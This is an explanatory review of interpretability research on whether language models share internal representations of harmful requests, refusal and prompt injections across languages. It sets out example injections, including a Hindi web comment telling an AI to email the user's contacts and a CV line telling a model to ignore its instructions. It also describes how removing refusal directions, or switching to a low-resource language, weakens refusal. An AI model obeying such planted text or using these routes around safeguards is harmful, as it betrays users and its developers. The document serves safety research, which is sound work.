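# Do language models represent instructions, harmful requests and prompt injections in the same way across languages?

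## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

Large language models are programs that generate text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers train them on text in many languages, then train them further to act as assistants, which includes declining harmful requests and ignoring instructions from sources they should not obey. Much of this later training uses English. Whether the trained behavior holds in Hindi or Yoruba depends partly on whether a model represents a harmful request or a planted command in the same way in each language. Researchers can examine this directly in models with public weights by reading and altering the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

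Suppose a company gives an assistant English instructions to summarise web pages for the user and never send the user's data anywhere. The user asks about a Hindi page, and a comment on the page, also in Hindi, tells any AI system to forget its earlier instructions and email the user's contacts to a certain address. The developers trained the model on thousands of English examples of this trick, and it almost always ignores such instructions in English. For that training to help here, the model would have to represent internally that the Hindi comment is an instruction and that it came from a web page, which has no authority to give one. Those representations would then have to affect the model's output as they do in English.

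Pages of this kind exist, although the exact combination is rare. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 38,675 web pages with planted instructions, most of which a deployed browser agent encountered on live sites between September 2025 and September 2026. In 24.4% of cases, the planted text shared no language with the page around it; most often, it was English text on a non-English page. Hindi appeared on 365 of the pages but in only 18 of the planted instructions. The count of 18 may be too low because the collection began with pages that a classifier or a list of text patterns had flagged, and these tools may have missed instructions in languages they handle badly. An attacker who learns that a defence works only in English can also switch to another language.

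### Internal states, directions and probes

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model that many of these studies use). Each layer computes an update from the vectors of the current token and the tokens before it, and adds that update to the current token's vector. This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the usual citation for this description. Here, a model's "internal state" means the residual stream at one token and one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final state into a probability for every possible next token.

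A single number in such a vector need not mean anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, points out that nothing in the residual stream singles out its individual coordinates, so a property may lie along any direction, meaning any fixed combination of the numbers. The claim that models store properties this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses "feature" broadly for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate in internal states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* judges the hypothesis to be a useful approximation that holds in some settings, not a law. This limits comparisons between languages, because a model could encode harmfulness along a direction in English but in a more complicated way in Hindi, and a study that looks only for directions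 would then report that the Hindi signal is missing.

The simplest way to find a direction is to average the model's states over prompts that have the property, average them over prompts that lack it, and subtract one average from the other. Another way is to train a linear probe, a classifier with one weight for each number in the state. It computes a score

z = w·h + b,

where h is the state, w the list of weights and b a constant, and then squeezes the score into a probability with the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Take a toy model whose states have only two numbers, and a probe for planted instructions with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A page with the state (1.5, 1) gets z = 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.73. A page at (0.5, 1) gets z = −1 and a probability of 0.27.

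Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three pages with planted instructions score 2, 1 and −0.5, while two clean pages score 0.5 and −1. The planted page scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a planted page and a clean one, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

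AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose translating the five pages into Hindi lowers every score by 3. The AUROC is still 0.83, but all five pages now score below zero, so a detector with its cut-off at zero flags none of them. A high AUROC in Hindi therefore shows that an English probe can rank Hindi pages, but not whether an English detector would work on them without adjustment. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) applies an English probe for unsafe prompts, unchanged, to other languages, and takes lower confidence as a sign that those languages have separate representations. But confidence also drops when all the scores shift together without changing order, so it needs to be reported alongside AUROC.

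Besides using probes and averaged directions, researchers decode intermediate states into words (the logit lens), copy states from one run of a model into another (activation patching), and break states down into many small features with sparse autoencoders.

### Refusal, injection and the languages involved

A refusal is a reply in which a model declines a request, typically with an apology and a reason. Models learn to refuse through safety fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on example conversations and on ratings of its own answers, so that it refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones. In several models, removing one "refusal direction" from the internal state undoes most of the effect of this training.

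Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, differs from a harmful request because the planted text need not ask for anything harmful in itself. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Models are vulnerable to this because they receive instructions and the data they are meant to process as one sequence of tokens, with no built-in boundary between them. An injection is direct when it is in the user's own prompt and indirect when it comes from an outside source, such as an email, a web page or the result of a tool call. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*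 (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes obeying an injection from being exposed to one. A model is exposed if the latest tool result contains an injection, whatever the model then does.

Developers try to supply the missing boundary by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks the sources of instructions, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user and tool. A model should follow a lower source only where it does not conflict with a higher one. If a developer's message tells the model to act as a maths tutor who must not give answers away, and a student begs for the answer, the model should offer a first step and hold the answer back. Text from a tool ranks lowest, so the Hindi comment in the opening example should not override the company's English instructions. *Language Shapes Instruction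 Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (Moon, Hwang and Jung, 2026) notes that because priority depends on an instruction's source, its language should make no difference. However, language did affect compliance in most of the 13 models tested.

Studies call a language high-resource or low-resource depending on how much training text exists for it, but the cut-offs vary. Developers seldom publish their training mix, so *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) groups languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Languages above 1% are high-resource (such as German and Japanese), those from 0.1 to 1% are medium (such as Hindi), and those below 0.1% are low (such as Yoruba). Averaged over three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, refusal of harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in the high group to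 78.9% in the medium group and 43.9% in the low group. Polish is in the high group here, but *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists it with Thai and Yoruba as mid- or low-resource.

Yoruba is also the only language in that study on which refusal largely breaks down. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) objects that resource status has more than one dimension, and that the failure may be specific to Yoruba. Aziz and colleagues' tests on six low-resource languages partly answer this objection. Hindi is a milder case, with far more text than any of those six, so results from Yoruba do not automatically carry over to it.

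### Four senses of "shared"

Researchers had reason to expect some sharing across languages well before chat assistants existed. They had aligned the word vectors of different languages using bilingual dictionaries, and then found that mBERT and XLM-R, multilingual text models from 2019 and 2020, roughly aligned languages without a dictionary. These findings concern words and general meaning. Models learn refusal and the instruction hierarchy later in training, so showing that these are also shared across languages requires separate evidence.

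The evidence comes in four forms, and papers use "shared", "universal" or "language-agnostic" for all of them.

1. Shared readout: a probe trained in one language works in another. Dong and colleagues trained a probe for injection exposure on English runs of Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, and it reached an AUROC of 0.940 on Chinese runs. A Chinese probe reached 0.953 on English ones.
2. Shared direction: the directions found separately in two languages point the same way. The measure is cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|), which is 1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.
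3. Shared effect: a state or direction taken from one language does the same thing when researchers insert it into, or remove it from, a run in another. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built a direction for unsafe tool calls from five languages and used it to steer Llama-3.1-8B in Arabic, which had contributed no data. Unsafe calls fell by about 22 percentage points.
4. Shared behaviour: the model refuses, or ignores injections, equally often in both languages.

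Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so even 0.3 is far from chance. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. They found a cosine of about 0.90 between the harmfulness direction in English and those in five Indian languages, including Hindi. But cosine ignores length. The gap between the average harmful and the average harmless state was 37.4 units long in English and only 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, so the signal there was much weaker, though it pointed in nearly the same direction.

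Each of these findings can hold without the next. For example, two languages can share a readout without sharing a direction. Suppose that, in the two-number toy model, a planted instruction moves the average state by (4, 0) in English and by (1, 3) in Hindi. The cosine between the two shifts is 0.32, but an English probe that uses only the first number still scores planted Hindi pages one unit above clean ones on average. If the pages' scores otherwise vary by less than half a unit either way, the probe's AUROC in Hindi is 1. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), which does not study languages, separates cosine from transfer for the same reason, since cosine compares the directions of two probes and transfer compares their predictions.

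A shared direction also doesn't guarantee a shared effect. Suppose English and Hindi have identical harmfulness directions, and the later layers produce a refusal only when a prompt's state lies more than 5 units along that direction. If an English prompt is at 4 and its Hindi translation is at 2, adding 2 units moves the English prompt to 6, and the model refuses. The same addition moves the Hindi prompt only to 4, and the model answers. Aziz and colleagues found something similar when they added a harmfulness direction from high-resource languages to the states of Qwen2.5-7B. Prompts in lower-resource languages needed a larger addition before refusal peaked. The effects of steering may also not depend on how closely languages are related. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) reports that steering with grammar probes worked in XGLM-1.7B, an older model that covers all 17 languages in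 the study, but not in proportion to the grammatical distance between the languages.

In practice, the widest gap is between shared effect and shared behaviour. When Wang and colleagues removed refusal directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai, compliance with harmful requests rose to around 90% or more across the languages where their models had normally refused. Without this intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. A model can therefore have a refusal mechanism that works across languages, even though harmful requests in some languages often fail to activate it.

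Equal behaviour across languages does not prove that a model uses the same internal representations for each. In tests by Moon and colleagues, GPT-5 kept 96 to 98% of its task score when a lower-ranking instruction contradicted a higher-ranking one, whichever of six languages the higher-ranking one was in. Separate, well-trained mechanisms for each language could produce the same figures, and outside researchers cannot inspect GPT-5's internals to check.

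How much the model's representations must be shared between English and Hindi depends on how the developers defend the assistant on the Hindi page. A monitor that reads internal states and raises an alarm needs a shared readout and a cut-off that suits Hindi. A defence that steers the model by adding a direction needs that direction to have a shared effect, at a strength that works in Hindi. If the developers rely on English fine-tuning alone, they have no separate component to recalibrate, and protection in Hindi depends entirely on how the fine-tuned model behaves in that language.

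## Decoding intermediate layers into words: do models work in English?

If a model turned every Hindi request into English before working on it, safety training in English would cover Hindi almost automatically. Several studies from 2024 and 2025 seemed to suggest that models do something close to this. Researchers converted the internal states of middle layers into words and found English ones, even when neither the prompt nor the answer contained any English. Later work has confirmed that the English words appear, but has raised serious doubts about what they show.

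### The logit lens

To turn its final state into next-token probabilities, a model first rescales the state to a standard length (normalisation). It then compares the state with the unembedding matrix, a table that holds one vector per token. The dot product of the state with a token's vector is that token's score, or logit. Finally, the softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. The state has the same number of entries at every layer, so a researcher can apply these steps early:

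p_ℓ = softmax(U · norm(h_ℓ)),

where h_ℓ is the state after layer ℓ, U is the unembedding matrix and p_ℓ is the resulting list of probabilities. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed this in 2020 and called it the logit lens.

Suppose a toy model has three tokens, "flower", "花" (Chinese for flower) and "mountain", whose vectors in U are (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). If the state at some middle layer is (2, 0, 5) and we leave out the normalisation, the scores are 4, 2 and −2. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, so the lens gives "flower". The third number in the state is the largest, but it doesn't affect the result because all three token vectors have a zero in that position. Later layers can still use it, for example to switch the answer into Chinese.

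### The English detour in Llama-2

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the lens to Llama-2, a family of Meta models trained on text that was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. One of their prompts lists four French words with their Chinese translations, in the form Français: "neige" - 中文: "雪". A fifth line gives the French word "fleur" and stops after the opening quotation mark of the translation, so the next token should be 花. At that position, the middle layers of the 7-billion-parameter model decoded to "flower", and only the last layers decoded to 花.

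Besides translation, the tests included repeating a word and filling a gap in a sentence such as "A ___ is used to play sports like soccer and basketball". To measure language by layer, the researchers picked 139 Chinese words that are a single token and have a single-token English translation. The probability of Chinese at each layer is the probability of the correct Chinese token, and the probability of English is that of the correct English token. Many German, French and Russian words take several tokens, so for those languages the researchers added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word, such as "f", "fl", "flow" and "flower" for "flower". They dropped words that begin with the same token as their English equivalent.

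When the 80-layer Llama-2-70B translated into Chinese, the decoded probabilities were spread almost evenly over the vocabulary up to layer 40. Their entropy was about 14 bits, where 15 would mean that all 32,000 tokens were equally likely. From layer 41 to 70, the entropy was 1 to 2 bits and the English word was more likely than the Chinese one. In the last ten layers, the Chinese word was more likely. The pattern was much the same in the smaller Llama-2 models, in Mistral-7B and for other languages. It also held for translation in Estonian, where only one of 99 test words was a single token, although the gap-filling task was too hard for the model. The one clear exception among the main languages was the task of repeating a Chinese word, where the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English or ahead of it. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenisation is the reason, since all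 their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones.

The paper suggests that Llama-2's middle layers hold concepts, and that after so much English training the concept of a flower lies closer to "flower" than to 花. It does not conclude that the model translates into English and works from there. The paper also reports how closely each state lines up with the token vectors in general, relative to how closely those vectors line up with one another. This "token energy" stayed at around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. Most of a middle-layer state therefore has little bearing on the next token, like the third number in the toy model.

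The two readings have different consequences for safety. If a model translates a harmful Hindi request into English, it would then process and refuse it as it would an English request. If the middle layers instead hold concepts biased towards English, the model may share the concept of a flower across languages without sharing whatever makes it refuse. Tests on words like "flower" and "snow" cannot show which reading is correct.

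### Free text, steering and mixtures of two languages

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had models write whole sentences instead of single words. They studied Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B, Gemma-2-27B and Aya-23-35B, a Cohere model built for 23 languages. The sentences were in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, with English as a baseline. For each word a model wrote, they collected the English words that the lens produced at intermediate layers, and GPT-4o graded from 1 to 5 how well the closest one matched the written word. A grade of 4 or more counted as "routed through English".

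In Mandarin, this share was 71% in Gemma, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya. Nouns and verbs made up most of it. When Llama continued a French sentence about a boat, the words for water, lake and sun appeared first in English, but "du" and "le" did not. The paper attributes the differences between models partly to the breadth of their training and partly to size, with smaller models relying more on English. The size explanation fits these results badly, because Aya has half as many parameters as Llama but the lowest share of the four.

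The count is also generous, because it requires only one English equivalent among the decoded words. GPT-4o looked only for English, so the count doesn't show how often a German equivalent could be decoded just as easily while a model wrote Dutch. The count also includes words spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in Dutch and English, though the paper marks them separately.

Schut and colleagues then changed the states as well as reading them. For each topic, they built a steering vector by subtracting the model's states on contrasting sentences from its states on sentences about the topic. They added this vector to the states while the model wrote, along with a second vector for the output language. They counted an attempt as a success if the sentence contained the target word without stuttering. Vectors built from English sentences generally worked best, even compared with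 vectors built from the output language. Schut and colleagues conclude that the models choose content words in an English-centred space, because vectors from every language should work equally well in a universal one.

That inference is questionable. Topic vectors from different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The English vectors may have worked better only because the model separates topics more sharply in English, as Sarvam-30B does with harmful and harmless prompts. A longer or less noisy vector would steer the model better even if it never worked in English.

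The interpolation experiment tests sharing in another way. Suppose the state for "hoofdstad van Canada" (Dutch for "capital of Canada") is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for Dutch, and the state for the English phrase is the sum of the same Ottawa part and a part for English. Mixing the two with a weight α between 0 and 1 then gives

α·h(Dutch phrase) + (1 − α)·h(English phrase) = h_Ottawa + α·h_Dutch + (1 − α)·h_English.

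If a model represents a fact in a form shared across languages, with the language as a separate component, then mixing the states from two languages should preserve the fact in full at any α and change only the language. The models behaved roughly this way. Accuracy on the mixtures generally lay between the accuracies in the two languages, while the language of the answer changed, with a general tendency towards English. This is not a strict test, because a model that simply followed whichever state carried more weight would also name the right city.

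The paper's only observation related to safety is that the lens sometimes produced vulgar words at intermediate layers in harmless sentences. In Llama-3.1-70B, the rate was 18.4% in Dutch, compared with 6.3% in English and 8.1% in German. Meta's safety tuning covered English and German but not Dutch, so Schut and colleagues suggest that models may need safety tuning in each language. The Mandarin result weakens this argument, because Meta's tuning also left out Mandarin, yet the rate there was 7.2%, lower than in German or French.

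### Models trained on more balanced data

Models trained on a different mix of languages decode differently in their middle layers, as expected if English dominates those layers because it dominated training. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three models of 13 billion parameters: Llama-2; Swallow, which is Llama-2 after further training on mostly Japanese text; and LLM-jp, trained from scratch on equal parts of English and Japanese. On 166 phrases with Japanese answers, Llama-2's middle layers decoded to English, Swallow's to a mixture, and LLM-jp's mainly to Japanese. In tests with other languages, LLM-jp's middle layers favoured English when the answer had to be in French and Japanese when it had to be in Chinese.

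The language that the middle layers decode into may also affect the model's answer. Zhong and colleagues put together a small set of questions whose answers differ between cultures, such as which month the school year begins in Japan. The middle layers leaned towards answers from the culture of the decoded language, and later layers shifted to answers from the culture that fitted the question.

*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) studies a model trained on many languages instead of two. It compares the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya-23 with Llama-3.1-8B and a Chinese adaptation of Llama-2 on 54 translation tasks in 13 languages. When Aya translated from English into Chinese, several languages reached noticeable probabilities between layers 20 and 27, including Japanese, which had no part in the task. English was still the strongest language in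 Aya, but Llama's middle layers decoded to little else. Across the tasks, the output language influenced the decoded words more than the input language did.

The finding about Japanese is somewhat uncertain, because Japanese and Chinese share many characters. For this reason, *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), which uses the lens on Qwen-3 and two Japanese models, groups Chinese and Japanese together as "non-English". Trinley and colleagues used a word list designed to limit this overlap, but some may remain.

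The same pattern appears during training. *OpenSeal* (2026) tracked two 7-billion-parameter models on a Chinese gap-filling task. At every stage of training, English appeared around layer 24 and Chinese in later layers. The English signal was generally weaker in the model trained on more varied multilingual text.

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, found signs that less English in the middle layers is a disadvantage for speakers of other languages. They gave multiple-choice questions to three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, from 2 to 32 billion parameters. One of the three test sets covered 122 languages. At each layer, they divided the decoded probability of the answer options in the question's language by that of the same options in English, then took the natural logarithm. A positive value means the options are more probable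 in the question's language than in English. If the Hindi options have a probability of 0.02 and the English ones 0.08, the value is ln(0.25), or about −1.4.

In the small models, the ratio was below zero through the middle layers. In larger models it tended to rise above zero, as it did from layer 22 onwards in Gemma-2-27B. Languages with a higher ratio tended to have lower accuracy, and the model's rankings of answer options in those languages tended to be less consistent with its rankings in other languages. The correlation between the ratio and this consistency varied widely. For Qwen on the 122-language test, it was −0.4 at 3 billion parameters, −0.2 at 7 billion and zero at 32 billion. On a test with only ten languages, it was about −0.9 at all three sizes.

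A correlation across languages could arise because models are worse at some languages, so Lim and colleagues also steered the models. They averaged the difference between the states on English questions and on their translations, and added this vector to the state at the end of a non-English question. Gemma-2-2B became more accurate and its answers matched its English ones more often, while subtracting the vector made it worse. The gains were much smaller in larger models. In Gemma-2-9B, the states for Yoruba stayed apart from those of other languages at every layer. This is consistent with the breakdown of refusal in Yoruba, although Lim and colleagues did not test refusal.

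Lim and colleagues take the English wording as a sign that the model is using its shared space, and the native-language wording as a sign that it no longer is. All their claims about sharing depend on this interpretation.

### One state, three answers

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, found that different methods mostly disagree about which language a model's internal state is in. They compared methods on up to 12 models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B and the Swiss model Apertus-8B, in up to 27 languages, including Hindi, Urdu and Marathi but not Yoruba. They first repeated the single-word tests. In Llama-2-7B, English again competed strongly in translations between two other languages. It competed less strongly in Aya-23-8B and least in Apertus.

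For ordinary text, which has no list of correct words to look up, they used three methods on the same states. The first used the raw logit lens to produce short continuations from intermediate layers, and a separate classifier identified their language. The second did the same with a tuned lens, which applies a learned correction before decoding. The third fitted a Gaussian mixture to the states at each layer without decoding them. The mixture has one bell-shaped cloud per language, placed where the states from text in that language lie, and a new state gets a probability for each language according to which clouds it falls into.

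On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the raw lens gave English a large share, while the tuned lens and the mixture favoured the language of the question. This gap was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1-8B, between the middle and the third quarter of the layers. Under the mixture, Aya-23 shifted markedly but temporarily towards English, while states in Apertus that left the question's language nearly always fell into the cloud of another non-English language. In OLMo-2-7B, which was trained mainly on English, the clouds hardly mixed at any layer. The mixture and the raw lens seldom picked the same language throughout the training of OLMo-2 and Apertus, the two models with public checkpoints.

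In the toy model, all of this can happen at once without any arithmetic error. Its state was (2, 0, 5), and the raw lens gave "flower" at 0.88. Now suppose that states from Chinese text average 5 on the third number and those from English text average 0, with a spread of 1 and no other difference. The mixture then assigns the state to Chinese with near certainty. A tuned lens trained on many examples in which a high third number precedes Chinese output may have learned to add 0.8 times the third number to the second. The state then becomes (2, 4, 5), the scores are 8 for "flower" and 10 for 花, and the tuned lens gives 花 at 0.88.

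The raw lens can mislead because it assumes that middle layers use the same coding as the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that this assumption often fails. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, the lens's top word was often just the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens favoured some tokens more than the model's real output did, with a bias of 4 to 5 bits in most layers. If such a bias favoured common English tokens, it would look like an English pivot. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, uses the lens only on the last ten layers because earlier readings can be poorly calibrated.

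Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to fix this. It replaces the state h_ℓ with A_ℓ·h_ℓ + b_ℓ, where A_ℓ is a matrix and b_ℓ a vector, and training adjusts both until the decoded probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible. This predicts the final output much better than decoding h_ℓ directly, but it can hide whether the model works in English. If a middle state stood for an English word and the model went on to print Chinese, training would make the lens decode that state as the Chinese word. Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens for this reason.

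The mixture doesn't use the vocabulary, but it only shows which language's text produced similar states, and that similarity may come from script or tokenisation rather than from the model using the language. Another problem is that, before fitting the mixture, Bayazit and colleagues compress the states to the few directions that hold 98% of their variance. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined a measure built on the same procedure, with 21 base models and ten languages. In Qwen3-8B, two directions out of thousands held 98% of the variance at the layer they examined, and most of the information about which language a text was in lay in the discarded directions. Without those directions, the clouds of states for different languages overlap, and the model appears to mix languages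 more than it does.

In other models, the measure understates sharing. It gave XGLM-4.5B, trained on 30 languages, the same near-zero score as OPT-6.7B, trained almost only on English. Yet after fine-tuning on English tasks, XGLM averaged 55% on the same tasks in other languages, while OPT averaged 41%. Another measure, the share of each state's five nearest neighbours in the full space that come from other languages, clearly separated the two models and had a correlation of 0.90 with transfer across all 21 models. Holmström and colleagues studied none of the model families that Bayazit and colleagues used, so it is unknown how much this problem affects the three-way comparison.

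They also found that two randomly chosen states in a model typically have a cosine similarity of 0.86 to 0.99, because all states share a large common offset. A high cosine similarity between a Hindi state and an English one is therefore not evidence that the model represents the two languages in the same way. The offset affects harmfulness and refusal directions less, because they are computed by subtracting one average state from another, which cancels it.

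Bayazit and colleagues cannot say which of their three methods is right, because there is no independent way to check which language a model "really" uses in its middle layers. It is unclear whether that question has a correct answer. Most of their models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Lim and colleagues' results suggest that larger models differ.

### From decoded words to safety signals

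Decoding still shows which words the model could produce from an intermediate state with no further processing. During a translation from French to Chinese, for example, the middle layers may decode to the English word "flower". In models trained mostly on English, this happens for many content words in many languages, which is useful evidence that the model has linked the meanings of those words across languages. Experiments that copy states from one run to another support the same conclusion, and *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) found that copying and the lens largely agree on the layers at which a default towards English appears.

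A safety-relevant signal need not correspond to a word. Suppose the lens, applied to the Hindi comment on the web page, produced "ignore" and "email" at layer 20. This would show that the model represents roughly what the comment is about, but not whether it also represents that the comment is a command and that it came from a source with no authority. Neither property is a likely next token, and either could lie in the part of the state that doesn't affect the lens's output, which is large according to the token-energy figures. Conversely, a model whose middle layers decode to Hindi throughout might still have the same harmfulness direction in both languages.

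Bayazit and colleagues compared base models with their chat versions, and their results support the same conclusion. They expected the training that turns a base model into an assistant to push the decoded language towards English, but it made little systematic difference. Models usually learn to refuse during this training, so the decoded language is a poor guide to whether refusal is shared across languages.

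In the one decoding result on prompt injection, Belrose and colleagues found that tuned-lens predictions changed across layers differently for prompts with and without an injection, often clearly enough for near-perfect detection. The detector used the whole sequence of predictions and did not depend on any particular word appearing. They did not test whether a detector built in one language works in another. Even if it did, that would not prove that the model itself uses the difference. To find that out, researchers have to alter the model's internal state and see whether its behaviour changes.

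## Copying internal states between languages: concepts, output language and tasks

The most direct way to make such a change is activation patching. A researcher runs a model on two prompts, saves the internal state at one token and layer of the first run, and writes it over a state in the second run:

h_i^(ℓ)(second run) ← h_k^(ℓ)(first run),

where ℓ is the layer, and k and i are the token positions in the two prompts. The second run then continues as usual. If its output changes, something in the copied state caused the change, which decoding alone can't establish.

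Patching also has limitations. A copied state contains everything the model has stored at that token, so finding out which part mattered requires further controls. If a patch has no effect, that may only mean that the model keeps the information at another token, or at several.

### Concepts

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) copied Llama-2-7B's internal states between word-translation prompts like the "fleur" one. In their main example, the first prompt is to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the second is to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the state at the last token of the first prompt to the last token of the second, one layer at a time, and averaged the results over 200 such pairs.

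Copying the last token's state at any layer up to 11 left the model's answer as the Chinese word for lemon. Copying it at layers 12 to about 16 changed the answer to "limone", Italian for lemon, and copying it at later layers changed the answer to "libro", Italian for book. The state therefore contains the output language several layers before it contains the concept. A state copied at layer 14 makes the model answer in Italian, but the model still gets the concept from earlier in the prompt, where it is still lemon.

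To change the concept but keep the output language, the researchers replaced the state at the French word for lemon, instead of at the end of the prompt, from a chosen layer onward. The model then gave the Chinese word for book, as long as the replacement began by about layer 15.

This could still happen without a shared concept, because the model might store "German book" as a unit and have a separate mechanism for translating from German into Chinese. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept over several languages. As with Schut and colleagues' mixtures of Dutch and English, averaging should blur the language but preserve a shared concept. If the languages had no common part, the model could not use the average. They took states from prompts with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian input words and inserted the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt.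 The correct Chinese word became more probable than with a state from a single prompt. Averaging over different prompts for the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the benefit came from mixing languages. Five other models, including Llama-2-70B and Aya-23-8B, showed the same improvement. Models could also define an averaged concept, and these definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those the models wrote when given the word itself.

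This is much better evidence for shared meaning than finding English words in the middle layers, because the model demonstrably uses the averaged state. The evidence covers simple words, mostly in European and East Asian languages, and the definition test used 200 words for things that are easy to picture. The order in which language and concept appear may depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues note that parallel work by Fierro and colleagues on recalling facts found the opposite order.

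### Output language

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer kept the content fixed and varied only the language. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction but badly in another, for example well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into English. They then copied the state at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time and only while the model produced its first token. Their main model was gemma-3-4b-pt, a Google model with 34 layers and no assistant training. They used 22 pairs of translation directions, with 60 to 550 sentences per pair.

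A copied state could help because it contains the sentence's content or because it contains something general, such as a push to write English. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers compared four kinds of donor (the state they inserted). The matched donor came from the successful run on the same sentence and is the only one that contains that sentence's content. The shuffled donor came from a successful run on a different sentence, and the mean donor was the average over all successful runs. The fourth donor was the failing run's own state plus the difference between the average successful state and the average failing one.

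In six of the pairs, the successful run translated into English and the failing run into another language. Qian and Scherrer scored the output against the correct English translation with chrF++, which measures overlap in characters and words on a scale from 0 to 100. Before layer 15, no donor raised the score by as much as 2 points. At layer 16, the matched and shuffled donors each raised it by 28.5 points, and the other two raised it slightly more. A state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, so the copied state at this layer pushed the output towards English. Between 68 and 94% of outputs were in English.

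Copying transferred content one layer later, at layer 17. In seven pairs of translation directions with the same target language, the matched donor improved the translation by 1.8 points at that layer, while the shuffled donor made it 2.4 points worse. The effect was far larger in a reading test with four answer options. The researchers chose 943 questions that the model had answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With shuffled and mean donors, it stayed near chance (0.25).

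The reading result is limited evidence of shared meaning. The researchers copied the state just before the answer, and the correct option has the same letter in both languages, so a state that contained only "the answer is C" would have had the same effect. The experiment shows that the model can use a result computed in one language during a run in another, but not that it represented the two passages alike before reaching the answer. In translation, the copied state might similarly contain little more than how the output sentence begins.

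A third stage appeared when the successful run translated into a language other than English. In most of these cases, copying changed the output language only from layers 22 to 24, and it did so much less often. The output switched from Khmer to Chinese in up to 44% of cases and from Khmer to Hindi in 42%, but from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish in 12% and from Ukrainian to Russian in 8%.

Qian and Scherrer conclude that the model first defaults to English, then adds content, and settles on the specific language late. Copying from a run meant to produce English cannot by itself reveal a default, so the argument depends on two other results. Donor runs with other target languages had no comparable effect at layer 16. The logit lens also showed that when the model translated from English into Nynorsk, the probability of English function words rose to 0.47 at layer 22 and fell back to 0.03 by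 the end. The paper extends the default to other high-resource languages in Latin script, which would fit the lemon experiment, where Italian took over at layer 12 of 32.

The same order appeared in two other base models, at different depths:

| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
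| Specific target language | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Fidelity of the sparse autoencoder | 0.90–0.96 | 0.45–0.73 | 0.26–0.55 |

In Llama, the first two stages are harder to separate because the switch to English built up gradually from layer 10 to layer 13, and the matched donor already had a small advantage at layer 13.

### What carries the language signal

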